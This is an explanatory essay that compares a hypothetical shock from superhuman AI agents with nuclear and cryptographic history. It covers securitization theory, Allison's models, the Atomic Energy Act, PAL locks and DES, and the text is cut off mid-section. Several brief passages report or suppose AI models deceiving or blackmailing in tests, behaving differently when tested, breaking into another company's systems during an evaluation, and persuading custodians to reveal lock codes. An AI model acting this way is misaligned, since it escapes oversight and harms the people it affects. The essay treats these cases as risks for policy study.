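# How national security agencies would respond to a sudden large population of superhuman AI agents

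## The scenario, and how security agencies meet something new

National security agencies identify threats to the state and act against them. They include intelligence services, the offices that control technology exports, and the military staffs that write war plans. Occasionally they face a capability shock, the sudden appearance of a technical ability that existing plans and rules did not provide for. The atomic bomb was one, and a sudden large population of superhuman AI agents would be another. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. No government has yet had to respond to millions of agents more capable than its best experts, so forecasts must rely on earlier shocks, the smaller AI events of 2025 and 2026, and crisis simulations.

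Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the scenario in concrete form in an essay of January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Suppose, he writes, that a "country of geniuses" appears somewhere in the world around 2027. It has 50 million inhabitants, each much more capable than any Nobel laureate. The inhabitants stand for copies of an AI model running in a data center. They have no bodies, but they can do whatever a person can do through a computer, which includes ordering materials, directing experiments, giving people instructions and controlling robots. For every cognitive action the rest of the world takes, they take ten. Amodei then asks what the national security advisor of a major state should worry about, and gives five answers:

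1. Autonomy. What does this country want, and could it dominate the world through better weapons, cyber operations, influence or manufacturing?
2. Misuse for destruction. If the geniuses follow anyone's instructions, terrorists could use some of them to do far more damage than they could alone.
3. Misuse for seizing power. A dictator or a rogue company might have built the country and might control it.
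4. Economic disruption. Even a peaceful country of geniuses could cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth radically.
5. Indirect effects. So much new technology, arriving so fast, could destabilize societies in ways nobody planned.

A competent official's report, Amodei thinks, would probably call this "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century". (He did not say which threat of a century ago he had in mind, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'Country of geniuses in a data center'*, pointed out.)

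Amodei has a stake in this debate. His company, Anthropic, builds frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. It supplies AI to American defense and intelligence agencies and is a party to several of the disputes of 2026. The business outlet Quartz read the essay partly as a positioning statement for Anthropic. His remedies deserve more suspicion than his premise. He wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China, which would handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and he wants democracies to arm themselves with AI, which Anthropic sells. But he also lists AI companies among the actors he fears and asks for hard limits on what democratic governments may do with AI at home.

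### The arithmetic of scale

Fifty million copies working at ten times human speed do as much work in a year as 500 million human experts.

The natural comparison is with the US intelligence community. The government keeps the size of that workforce secret, but the fiscal 2013 budget request, leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, put it at 107,035, according to The Independent. The Tech's *Leaked document outlines US spending on intelligence* (2013) notes that this figure excludes tens of thousands of supporting contractors. ClearanceJobs' *The True Scale of U.S. National Security* (2025) gives a range of 100,000 to 120,000, so the total has probably not changed much since. In 2009 the director of national intelligence spoke of "almost 100,000 people" in March and of a "200,000-person" enterprise in September. Aftergood (2009), in *DNI Announces $75 Billion Intelligence Budget*,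 explains that the second figure was higher because it included military intelligence.

Using the leaked headcount, the country of geniuses does about 4,700 times as much work as the intelligence community, so it finishes a year of the community's work in a little under two hours. Using the 200,000 figure, it takes three and a half hours. Adding every soldier, Pentagon civilian and contractor in the ClearanceJobs estimate brings the American side to roughly 3.5 million people, and the country of geniuses still does about 140 times as much work.

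These inputs are uncertain. In the passage that gives the ten-to-one figure, Amodei also says AI systems can run "hundreds of times faster" than humans, and his formal definition has millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed. But even one million copies at ten times human speed would do about 93 times the work of the intelligence community. A comparison in expert-years also doesn't account for the fact that the copies don't sleep. The more serious objection is that thinking is often not the bottleneck. Amodei concedes that the physical world or slow software may hold the agents back, and a cell culture would take as long to grow for fifty million agents as for one.

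The agents' speed would probably cause an agency more trouble than their number. A thirty-day review among departments would give the agents the equivalent of three hundred days. Legislation is slower still. In another essay, Amodei writes that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the full country of geniuses in the years that Congress can take to act. Agencies could run agents of their own, and Amodei argues that only comparably powerful AI could supply a defense. If officials come to agree, one of their first demands will be access to the best models.

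### Who would notice, and what they could do

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists 18 elements in the US intelligence community, nine of them inside the Defense Department. Congress appropriated $101.1 billion for them in fiscal 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the other elements. The CIA collects foreign intelligence and carries out covert action when the president directs it. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts signals, protects government information and runs operations on computer networks. Others build and operate satellites, interpret imagery or study foreign armed forces.

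These agencies' powers are mostly for gathering information abroad. Their first sign of the scenario might be a series of network intrusions too skilled and too numerous for any known group, or unusual talk among a foreign laboratory's staff. If the AI agents appeared in an American data center, America's foreign intelligence agencies would likely hear about it from the company or the FBI, because American law restricts how they may collect information on Americans.

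The National Intelligence Council, a small analytic body inside ODNI, then has to combine the fragments into one judgment, and it is in poor shape. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) reported that ODNI had fallen from about 2,000 employees to little more than half that in eighteen months. About 20 people had left the council, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe. By November a new director, Jay Clayton, was asking some former staff to return, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). With ODNI weakened, each agency would be more likely to take its own interpretation of the shock straight to the White House.

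The main American export-control office is the Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Commerce Department. It can require a license before a company sends listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, refuse the license, put foreign firms on a restricted list, and penalize violators. It gets its information from license applications, shipping records and tips from manufacturers, so it would tend to notice hardware, such as a jump in chip orders or a shipment taking a strange route through a third country. It might well notice the data center before anyone noticed the AI agents running there. Once the chips are installed, the bureau has much less control over them.

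Military planners work in the Joint Staff at the Pentagon and in the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American forces in each region or domain. They write the plans from which the president and the secretary of defense choose, but cannot order an attack themselves. They would probably be the last of the three groups to notice the AI agents, when an adversary's drones or cyber operations stopped performing as the plans assume. The intelligence they receive describes foreign forces, their equipment and their locations, so it would not cover a data center. They would be most alarmed by the threat to nuclear deterrence that Amodei describes, in which powerful AI might find ways to locate missile submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches.

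### Securitization: who has to be persuaded

Two theories from political science describe how such agencies behave. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the first, securitization, in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In their account, even a dangerous issue becomes a security issue only when somebody with standing presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value and an audience agrees. That agreement permits measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or emergency powers.

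Amodei's essay fits the first half of this theory, because it describes a threat in terms of survival and addresses people who could act. But he also complains that many US policymakers see nothing to worry about, so by the theory's test his essay was only an attempt at securitization.

Securitization theory distinguishes what is threatened from what threatens it. In this scenario, officials could present at least three things as the threat: a rival state that has the agents, a terrorist who gains use of them, or the agents themselves. Officials who mainly fear a rival state have reason to build faster and guard secrets, while those who mainly fear the agents have reason to slow down and check them. Which threat officials prioritize may matter more for safety than whether securitization happens at all.

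In this scenario, the theory predicts that senior officials would soon describe AI as a matter of national survival, that the president and congressional leaders would accept this, and that classification, limits on publication and unusual powers over companies would follow. It would count against the theory if officials talked this way and only ordinary hearings and rule-making followed, or if secrecy and special powers arrived without such talk because clerks applied existing classification rules.

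It is hard to tell when an audience has agreed, and *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the research, finds the original criteria vague. One scholar has proposed treating a change of policy as the sign of acceptance. But policies change by degrees, and if the change is the evidence that people accepted the threat, their acceptance cannot also explain the change. Different audiences can also disagree. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but won the vote in Parliament, which was enough. The review therefore recommends looking for the "enabling audience", the one whose assent empowers somebody to act. In the United States, that would be the president for most purposes, and Congress for money and new laws. A fair test requires finding their assent first, in a vote or a signed order, before looking for the exceptional measures.

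### Allison: routines and turf

In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and responded with a naval blockade. Graham Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968) explains that decision with three different models. Model I treats a government as a single rational actor that picks the best means to its ends. Model II treats it as a loose collection of organizations, each running its existing routines. Model III treats policy as the result of bargaining among officials whose views tend to follow from the posts they hold.

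According to Model II, the best guide to what an organization will do tomorrow is what it is doing today. Leaders do choose, but from options that their organizations have rehearsed.

The discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba shows how this works. On 12 September a CIA agent there saw the rear of one. His report reached headquarters on 21 September, which was about the normal transmission time. On 19 September, before it arrived, the top intelligence board had met and concluded that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. By 4 October there were enough suspicious signs that a committee decided to send a U-2 spy plane over the west of the island. The successful flight took place ten days later, on 14 October. During those ten days, the State Department pressed for something less risky, such as drones, while the Air Force and the CIA fought over whose pilot would fly. The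 Air Force won, and its pilots then had to train on the CIA's modified aircraft. In ten days, agents running at ten times human speed would each do a hundred days of work, and 50 million of them would complete nearly 14 million expert-years.

Routines also shaped the options. President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first liked a "surgical" air strike on the missile sites. The Air Force already had contingency plans for dealing with Castro, and the plan it produced called for bombing on a huge scale. Its commander told Kennedy he could not promise that a small strike would be more than ninety percent effective. Allison says this was false. So Kennedy chose the blockade partly because the Air Force had described the air strike inaccurately.

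A smaller example of Allison's is more relevant to AI. In March 1940 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, asked for a new branch in Army intelligence to evaluate information. Army intelligence got more people but assigned them to its existing work on spies and subversion, and in December 1941, the month of Pearl Harbor, it was doing little else. Agencies given new money for "AI risk" could easily spend it on work they already do.

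Under Model II, the NSA would treat the agents as a problem of networks and signals, the Commerce Department would write a licensing rule, and military planners would adapt an existing plan, quite possibly one about China. Under Model III, there would also be an early fight over who is in charge, ending in a settlement that none of the parties would have designed. It would count against Allison if, within the first weeks, an agency did something important for which it had no staff, routine or budget. It would also count against him if agencies willingly gave up authority or gave advice that went against their own missions. But he allows that undeniable failure in a major crisis can bring dramatic change, because outsiders demand it and new people replace the old. So a capable new agency would surprise him in the first month but not in the second year.

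Neither theory yields precise forecasts. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the internal logic of all three models and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that even the revised 1999 book version does not explain the missile crisis. Allison himself claimed to identify only tendencies that hold "more or less".

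Securitization predicts a break with normal practice, while Model II predicts more of the same, but both could be right at the same time. A president could declare an emergency, and the agencies could respond by doing much more of what they were already doing. This combination seems the most likely.

### Alignment, AI security and three questions

Whether that would be good or bad depends on the difference between alignment and AI security, which officials often blur. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. AI security means protecting AI systems from theft, sabotage and misuse by people. Amodei's first worry is about alignment. His second and third are mostly about people, and AI security is a large part of the answer to them.

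Protecting a model from theft and aligning it are separate problems. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. Keeping the weights from foreign spies doesn't make a model with bad aims any less dangerous to the people who use it. A thief who steals a well-behaved model can also retrain it to behave badly. Alignment is the less settled engineering problem. Amodei describes training as closer to growing something than to building it, and notes that models have shown deception and blackmail in tests. Faults can also stay hidden during testing, since models behave differently in different circumstances. He rejects the claim that misalignment is inevitable, but treats it as a real risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation, with no human thief involved.

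Security agencies have well-established routines for AI security, such as vetting, counter-espionage and isolated networks, but few for alignment. Their experience with moles may partly carry over, because an AI agent with hidden aims resembles a disloyal insider who has passed vetting, and logging, compartments and surprise checks help against both. But those methods are meant to catch disloyal people, not to make people loyal, and agencies have never faced a mole that existed in 50 million copies, all with the same flaw.

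Any response to a capability shock raises three questions. The first is whether it helped or hindered alignment. Bombs and ciphers have no aims, so in the older cases the nearest equivalent is whether the response made the technology less likely to do something its operators did not intend, such as explode by accident.

Security work crowds out safety research if safety research loses money, staff, access or openness as a result. Proving this requires evidence of a specific loss, not just a growing security budget. For example, managers may have reassigned a safety team, or a researcher may no longer have been able to publish a paper.

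The hardest of the three questions to answer from the record is whether it sped up racing, in which developers go faster and accept more risk because they fear a rival will get there first. Officials often cite a rival's progress to justify what they already wanted to do, and the rival might have sped up anyway.

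## Nuclear weapons, 1945 to 1962: secrecy, threat estimates and safety engineering

The atomic bomb is probably the best-documented capability shock, because the US government has declassified much of what its officials wrote at the time. It was also sudden, since few people, even at the top of the government, knew what the Manhattan Project was for until one of its bombs destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Congress then had to make policy on a weapon that most of its members had just learned about from the newspapers.

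### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The first people to keep atomic secrets were scientists acting on their own. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the physicist Leo Szilard began asking colleagues in February 1939 to withhold results on nuclear fission, for fear of helping Nazi Germany. In April 1940 an admiral told the scientists to impose whatever censorship they liked, since the government would do nothing. Withholding at least one paper seems to have mattered. The paper showed that graphite works well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

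The Army took over the project in 1942 and imposed much stricter secrecy. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, allowed each person only the information needed for their own job. This could leave workers unaware of what they were handling, which made it harder to handle safely. According to Quist, the rule significantly delayed the work at least once, and allegedly almost led to an accidental chain reaction at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

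When the war ended, Groves expected Congress to pass a bill that Army lawyers had drafted. Many atomic scientists lobbied against it and found an ally in Brien McMahon, a first-term senator whose bill put civilians in charge and left basic science free. In February 1946, Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The historian Alex Wellerstein says in *Liminal 1946* (2013) that Groves wasn't very worried about the ring, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he thought important. But the leak ruined the case against secrecy, and in April McMahon's committee rewrote the bill. The scientists barely resisted. Wellerstein says their movement was losing strength and they mostly wanted a law that didn't put the military in charge of everything.

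The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a category of information called "restricted data". It covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material such as plutonium, and getting power from that material, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it could safely publish.

Restricted data is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, whereas other information ordinarily becomes secret only when an official decides that it should be. Officials can only decide to release restricted data. Quist calls it "born classified". It doesn't have to belong to the government, so a private citizen who worked out something about bombs could lack the clearance to keep their own notes. Wellerstein says the drafters weren't thinking about private discoveries, because the same law gave the government a monopoly on most nuclear technology. He thinks the arrangement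 is probably unconstitutional. The government has sued a private party over it only once, in 1979, to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case when much the same information appeared elsewhere.

Five civilians ran the commission, which owned all fissionable material in the country and nearly every plant that could make it. The armed forces kept a good deal of influence. A serving officer had to head the weapons division, and a Military Liaison Committee could take its objections to the secretaries of war and the navy. Either secretary could then appeal to the president. The FBI had to investigate anyone who worked with restricted data. A spy who meant to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

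Securitization theory fits this case fairly well. Officials presented the bomb's secrets as a matter of survival, Congress accepted that claim by passing a law, and controls with no peacetime precedent followed. Allison's Model II also fits, because much of what Congress enacted was the Army's wartime practice. At its first meeting, in November 1946, the commission adopted the Army's declassification system.

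The Act required the commission to take back fissionable material from any user who ignored its standards for protecting health and preventing explosions. But the commission also made the bombs and promoted the industry, and Congress didn't separate regulation from promotion until 1974.

### Why international control failed

The historian Barton Bernstein found that in 1946 American scientists put far more energy into fighting for civilian control in the domestic law than into examining their government's plans for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, cite this as one way domestic politics weakened the international effort. It is an early case of crowding out, though of time and attention rather than money.

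In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. The committee's technical advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, wanted this because they assumed that inspectors alone could never prevent cheating. The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no single state could seize them all if the system collapsed. It would also do frontier research, since an agency that only enforced rules might not recognize a new danger. The advisers made at least one technical mistake in thinking that they could "denature" uranium so that nobody could use it in weapons.

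Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch's version added swift punishment for violators, removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, and began with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States kept its bombs until later. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium resources and the state of its research, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both before he decided whether to continue. The Soviet counterproposal was equally one-sided, requiring the United States to destroy its bombs within three months and leaving each country to punish its own violators. In December the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further because of the prospect of a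 Soviet veto in the Security Council.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a better plan than Baruch's would have worked, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet secrets that Stalin thought vital. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables from Stalin's files, which show that in November 1946 he approved a call for permanent international inspection. But he had launched a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet plan, said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

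The Soviet program began before the secrecy law and Baruch's bargaining, so neither can have started it. Wartime secrecy is a likelier cause. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, argued that hiding the science would only encourage the Soviets to build a bomb in secret, as Summerscales (2026) notes in *The Race to Nonproliferation*. But Stalin already knew about the Manhattan Project from his spies, and he knew from Hiroshima that it had worked, so more American openness might not have changed much.

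Secret information also leaked in ways officials didn't foresee. In August 1945 Groves approved an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, partly to set limits on what people could discuss. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. The report's first edition mentioned an unexpected problem in the plutonium reactors, and Groves removed that mention from the second. According to Richard Rhodes's history *Dark Sun* (1995), the Soviets compared the two editions and noticed the deletion.

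### The Soviet test and the hydrogen bomb

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates had to predict when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how its predictions became more precise but less accurate. In October 1946 the office expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. It repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, found that the office gave mid-1953 again on 20 September. American aircraft had already collected fallout by then, and Truman announced the test three days later.

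The main error was to underestimate the Soviet supply of uranium. Western geologists knew of no high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and analysts also assumed that Western export controls were limiting its access to equipment. But in January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Still, the analysts relied on prewar geological surveys and concluded that the Soviets couldn't have that much uranium.

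Steury suggests that they trusted hard scientific data too much and human sources too little. The office was also busy with other issues, such as Berlin and the Italian elections, and devoted none of its roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 to the Soviet bomb. Agencies judging a rival's AI program would be tempted to make the same mistake by counting its chips and inferring how far it could have progressed.

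The American response centered on the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would use an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Atomic Energy Commission said the weapon would "obliterate an area of 100 or more square miles". The commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to build it. The committee met on 29 and 30 October and heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, among others. All eight members present opposed the project (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

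The advisers opposed building the hydrogen bomb partly because, once designers had solved the problem of ignition, there would be "no limit to the explosive power of the bomb itself" except the difficulty of delivering it, according to the text in Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. They argued that such a weapon couldn't be confined to military targets, so building it meant accepting the slaughter of civilians as a policy. The majority thought the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage". They acknowledged that the Soviets might build one anyway, but argued that an American program wouldn't deter them from trying, and that the United States could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs if the Soviets ever used a hydrogen bomb. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate opinion proposing that the United States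 first invite other countries to renounce the weapon. When the committee met again in December, no member wished to change his view.

Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950. The Joint Chiefs had told him it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and influential members of Congress wanted it. In Rhodes's account, Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build it. They said yes, and he replied that in that case he had no choice. The meeting took about seven minutes. His question was reasonable, but it didn't address the committee's main point that a Soviet hydrogen bomb wouldn't make an American one necessary.

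Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's opposition had been basically correct. The dates give him some support. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one in November 1955, which suggests that Washington could have waited a while without falling far behind. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have treated American restraint as a trick or as stupidity. If he was right, waiting would not have stopped the Soviet program.

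Scientists who opposed building the hydrogen bomb fared badly. In March 1950 *Scientific American* was about to publish an article on the bomb by one of them, the leading physicist Hans Bethe. Quist reports that, at the Atomic Energy Commission's request, the magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In 1954 the commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance, after hearings in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was part of the case against him. That ended his influence on nuclear policy. The government's best-known adviser on the dangers of the technology could no longer see the information he needed to advise it, and his colleagues could see what might happen to them if they disagreed.

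### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket able to do that could also carry a warhead to the United States. In December 1957 American intelligence judged that the Soviet program for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) had an extremely high priority and might be on a "crash" basis. Over the next four years the agencies argued about how many missiles the program would produce, and politicians spoke of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor.

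Their estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers for mid-1961 fell sharply as the date approached and passed.

| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBM launchers, 1961 |
|---|---|
| National estimate issued in early 1960 | 140 to 200 |
| National estimate of June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| National estimate of September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Number that historians now usually give | 4, plus test pads |

The early figure was therefore about 35 to 50 times too high. The September 1961 estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, attributes the "sharp downward revision" to new information. A 1975 CIA essay describes the dispute as an information gap, which spies, intercepted communications and photographs closed in late 1961. Most of the photographs came from the new Corona satellites.

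Missing information is only part of the explanation. In April 1960 a small working group from the armed services, the CIA and the NSA reported that it could find only one operational ICBM site, the test range at Tyuratam. Its chairman briefed Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence. The government responded by setting up a permanent working group, but more than a year later the official estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers. A CIA memorandum of September 1961, in the State Department's published records, gives the agencies' own figures for mid-1961, which ran from "a few" to 125. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles bought in response, was near the top of that range, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, were at the bottom. Allison's Model III, in which officials' views follow from their posts, predicts roughly this pattern.

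The error contributed to the American missile buildup. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and in early 1961 he asked Congress for more Minuteman missiles and Polaris submarines. When the estimated gap disappeared in September, he didn't reverse the buildup. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs. That year Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said the country wouldn't have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. McNamara was defending his own record, and some of the missiles were bought to placate the Air Force and Congress. Still, the evidence of racing is stronger here than in 1946, because American leaders bought weapons to catch up when they believed they were behind, and kept buying after they learned they were ahead. Many historians think the resulting American lead was one of Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba.

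Sputnik affected science very differently from Hiroshima. In February 1958 the Pentagon created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to pursue projects that the military services might neglect. ARPA began with space and missile defense, but in the 1960s it paid for much of the early university research in computing and AI, most of it unclassified. In September 1958 Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which put nearly a billion dollars over four years into student loans, graduate fellowships, and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. The law required students who took the money to swear that they didn't support subversive organizations, and several universities refused to take part until Congress repealed that requirement in 1962.

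So officials can declare something a matter of national survival and respond by funding open research. Securitization theory predicts secrecy, so it doesn't explain this very well. The response differed plausibly because Americans in 1945 thought they had a secret to protect, while in 1957 they thought they had fallen behind and needed more scientists. The US government might therefore fund open research more generously if the AI agents appeared abroad than if they appeared in the United States.

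### Accidents and locks

Early atomic bombs were fairly safe in storage because crews kept the nuclear core apart from the rest of the weapon. During the 1950s designers began sealing the core inside, which made weapons quicker to use but raised the risk that an accident would cause a nuclear explosion. These bombs work by detonating explosives around the core at many points at once, which squeezes it evenly. A crash, a fire or a bullet might set off the explosives at only one point. Engineers call a weapon "one-point safe" if this would produce practically no nuclear explosion. Under the standard the United States later adopted, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT from such a detonation must be less than one in a million.

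Some designs already in service didn't meet that standard. In 1960 and 1961, during a moratorium on nuclear testing, Los Alamos secretly ran a series of tiny experiments to find the problems and fix them. These experiments are the closest equivalent in the nuclear record to alignment work, since the aim was to stop a weapon from doing something nobody intended.

In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) recounts how one of the bombs went through most of the steps needed to detonate. A government engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The public learned of his conclusion in 2013, after Schlosser obtained the report through a freedom of information request.

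Permissive action links address a different danger, the unauthorized use of a weapon. In a document released by the National Security Archive, a government task force described the device as a combination lock on the warhead. The custodians would receive the combination only when the president had authorized firing. By 1960 American weapons stood on allied bases in Europe, in some places guarded by a single American sentry. Members of Congress who toured the bases with Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos scientist, came home alarmed. According to the National Security Archive, officials worried about "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one", and Kennedy stopped sending weapons to Europe until there was a plan to install the locks.

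On 6 June 1962, in the White House memorandum *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), Kennedy committed the government to buying permissive links for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, including those for American forces. He chose from options drawn up by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Nine months later the National Security Council, in *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963), made the project one of the government's most urgent programs.

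Many officers disliked the locks. A weapon must always work when the president orders it and never work otherwise. Schlosser shows that the armed services usually cared more about the first requirement, while the weapons engineers worried about the second. The officers had good reason to object, because the same task force that urged production of the locks feared that an attack might destroy NATO's weapons before anyone could authorize their use, and waiting for a code would add to the delay. They also won much of the argument outside Europe. In August 1963 the Defense Department put off a decision on locks for the long-range missiles in the United States until it had a feasibility study (*Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963). The Navy's submarine missiles went without the locks for decades.

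Secrecy didn't prevent safety engineering in this case, and the people who did the work were all insiders with clearances. But the push came from outside the military chain of command, from Congress, the laboratories and the president's science adviser. It also came late, seventeen years after Hiroshima, when the country had well over 20,000 warheads. Work on the locks progressed further than work on accident safety. Schlosser describes engineers at the Sandia weapons laboratory who spent much of the 1970s and 1980s trying to persuade the services to modify or retire bombs that a fire might set off. In the report's terms, Kennedy's highest-priority program was closer to AI security than to alignment. Officials readily understood the danger of a thief or a madman, but found it harder to pay for protection against accidents with their own weapons.

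### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The commission created in 1946 took over an industry that the government had built and paid for. By contrast, private companies develop frontier AI models, and millions of people use them. A rule that made AI research secret from the moment it is produced would apply to products already on sale and findings already in print, and the restricted-data system has had trouble with private work in particular. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. An AI race could therefore last longer.

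A bigger difference is that AI agents can be copied. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan concentrated on uranium because without it, in Wellerstein's words (quoted by Summerscales), "no amount of knowledge could possibly make an atomic bomb". A spy who stole a bomb design still needed mines, reactors and several years, whereas one who steals model weights needs enough computers to run them. Secrecy is therefore more valuable for weights than it was for bomb designs, and a single failure is much more damaging.

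Finally, a bomb has no aims, so it can't behave differently when it is being tested. If engineers detonate a warhead's explosive at one point and measure no nuclear yield, they have learned something about every warhead of that design. An AI agent might behave differently during a test. Permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, also depend on the weapon never trying to find out its own code. Agents more capable than the people who lock them in could look for the code or persuade a custodian to hand it over.

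## The NSA and code-breaking research, 1975 to 2000 and in 2026

A government project produced the atomic bomb, so in 1945 officials started out with most of the secrets. The NSA has never had that advantage in modern cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, because universities and companies invented much of it. The agency also has to both break foreign codes and protect American ones, and a published discovery often helps with one job and hurts the other. Between 1975 and 2000 it tried several ways to control outside research, and most failed. In 2026, according to press reports, it asked a few AI companies to pause some of their work on codes, and they did.

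### The Data Encryption Standard

In March 1975 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, published a proposed cipher for unclassified government data. IBM had designed it with advice from the NSA. In 1977 it became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which banks soon used too. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret number called a key. Anyone who can try every possible key can read the message. Each extra bit (binary digit) doubles the number of possible keys, so a longer key is safer. According to a declassified internal NSA history, the agency wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48 and compromised with IBM on 56.

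That left about 72 quadrillion keys, 256 times fewer than with 64 bits. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford, estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could search them all in about a day. Hardly anyone but an intelligence agency could afford one, which was presumably the reason for the shorter key. That advantage was gone by 1998, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000.

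The tables of numbers at the heart of DES protected it against a powerful attack that was not yet public. Nobody would explain how the designers had chosen the tables, so critics also suspected the NSA of hiding a weakness in them. Around 1990 two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published the attack, called differential cryptanalysis, which worked well against several other ciphers but surprisingly badly against DES. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that his team had known about the attack in 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret, because publishing them would have revealed the attack and deprived the United States of an advantage over other countries. The NSA's history gives the agency some of the credit for strengthening the tables, while Coppersmith gives most of it to IBM.

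So the NSA weakened DES against opponents with a large budget and helped to strengthen it against everybody else. The nearest equivalent to alignment here is whether a cipher is as secure as its users think, and by that measure the agency's help was mixed. Keeping the attack secret also did harm, because other designers went on making ciphers vulnerable to it for about sixteen years.

### A warning letter and a voluntary system

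Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, for example by courier. Diffie and Hellman's *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976) proposed a way around this, called public-key cryptography. Each person has two keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can use the published key to lock a message, but only the owner's private key will open it. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical public-key system, RSA. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had worked out the same ideas a few years earlier and kept them secret until 1997, but this delayed the public discovery of RSA by only about four years.

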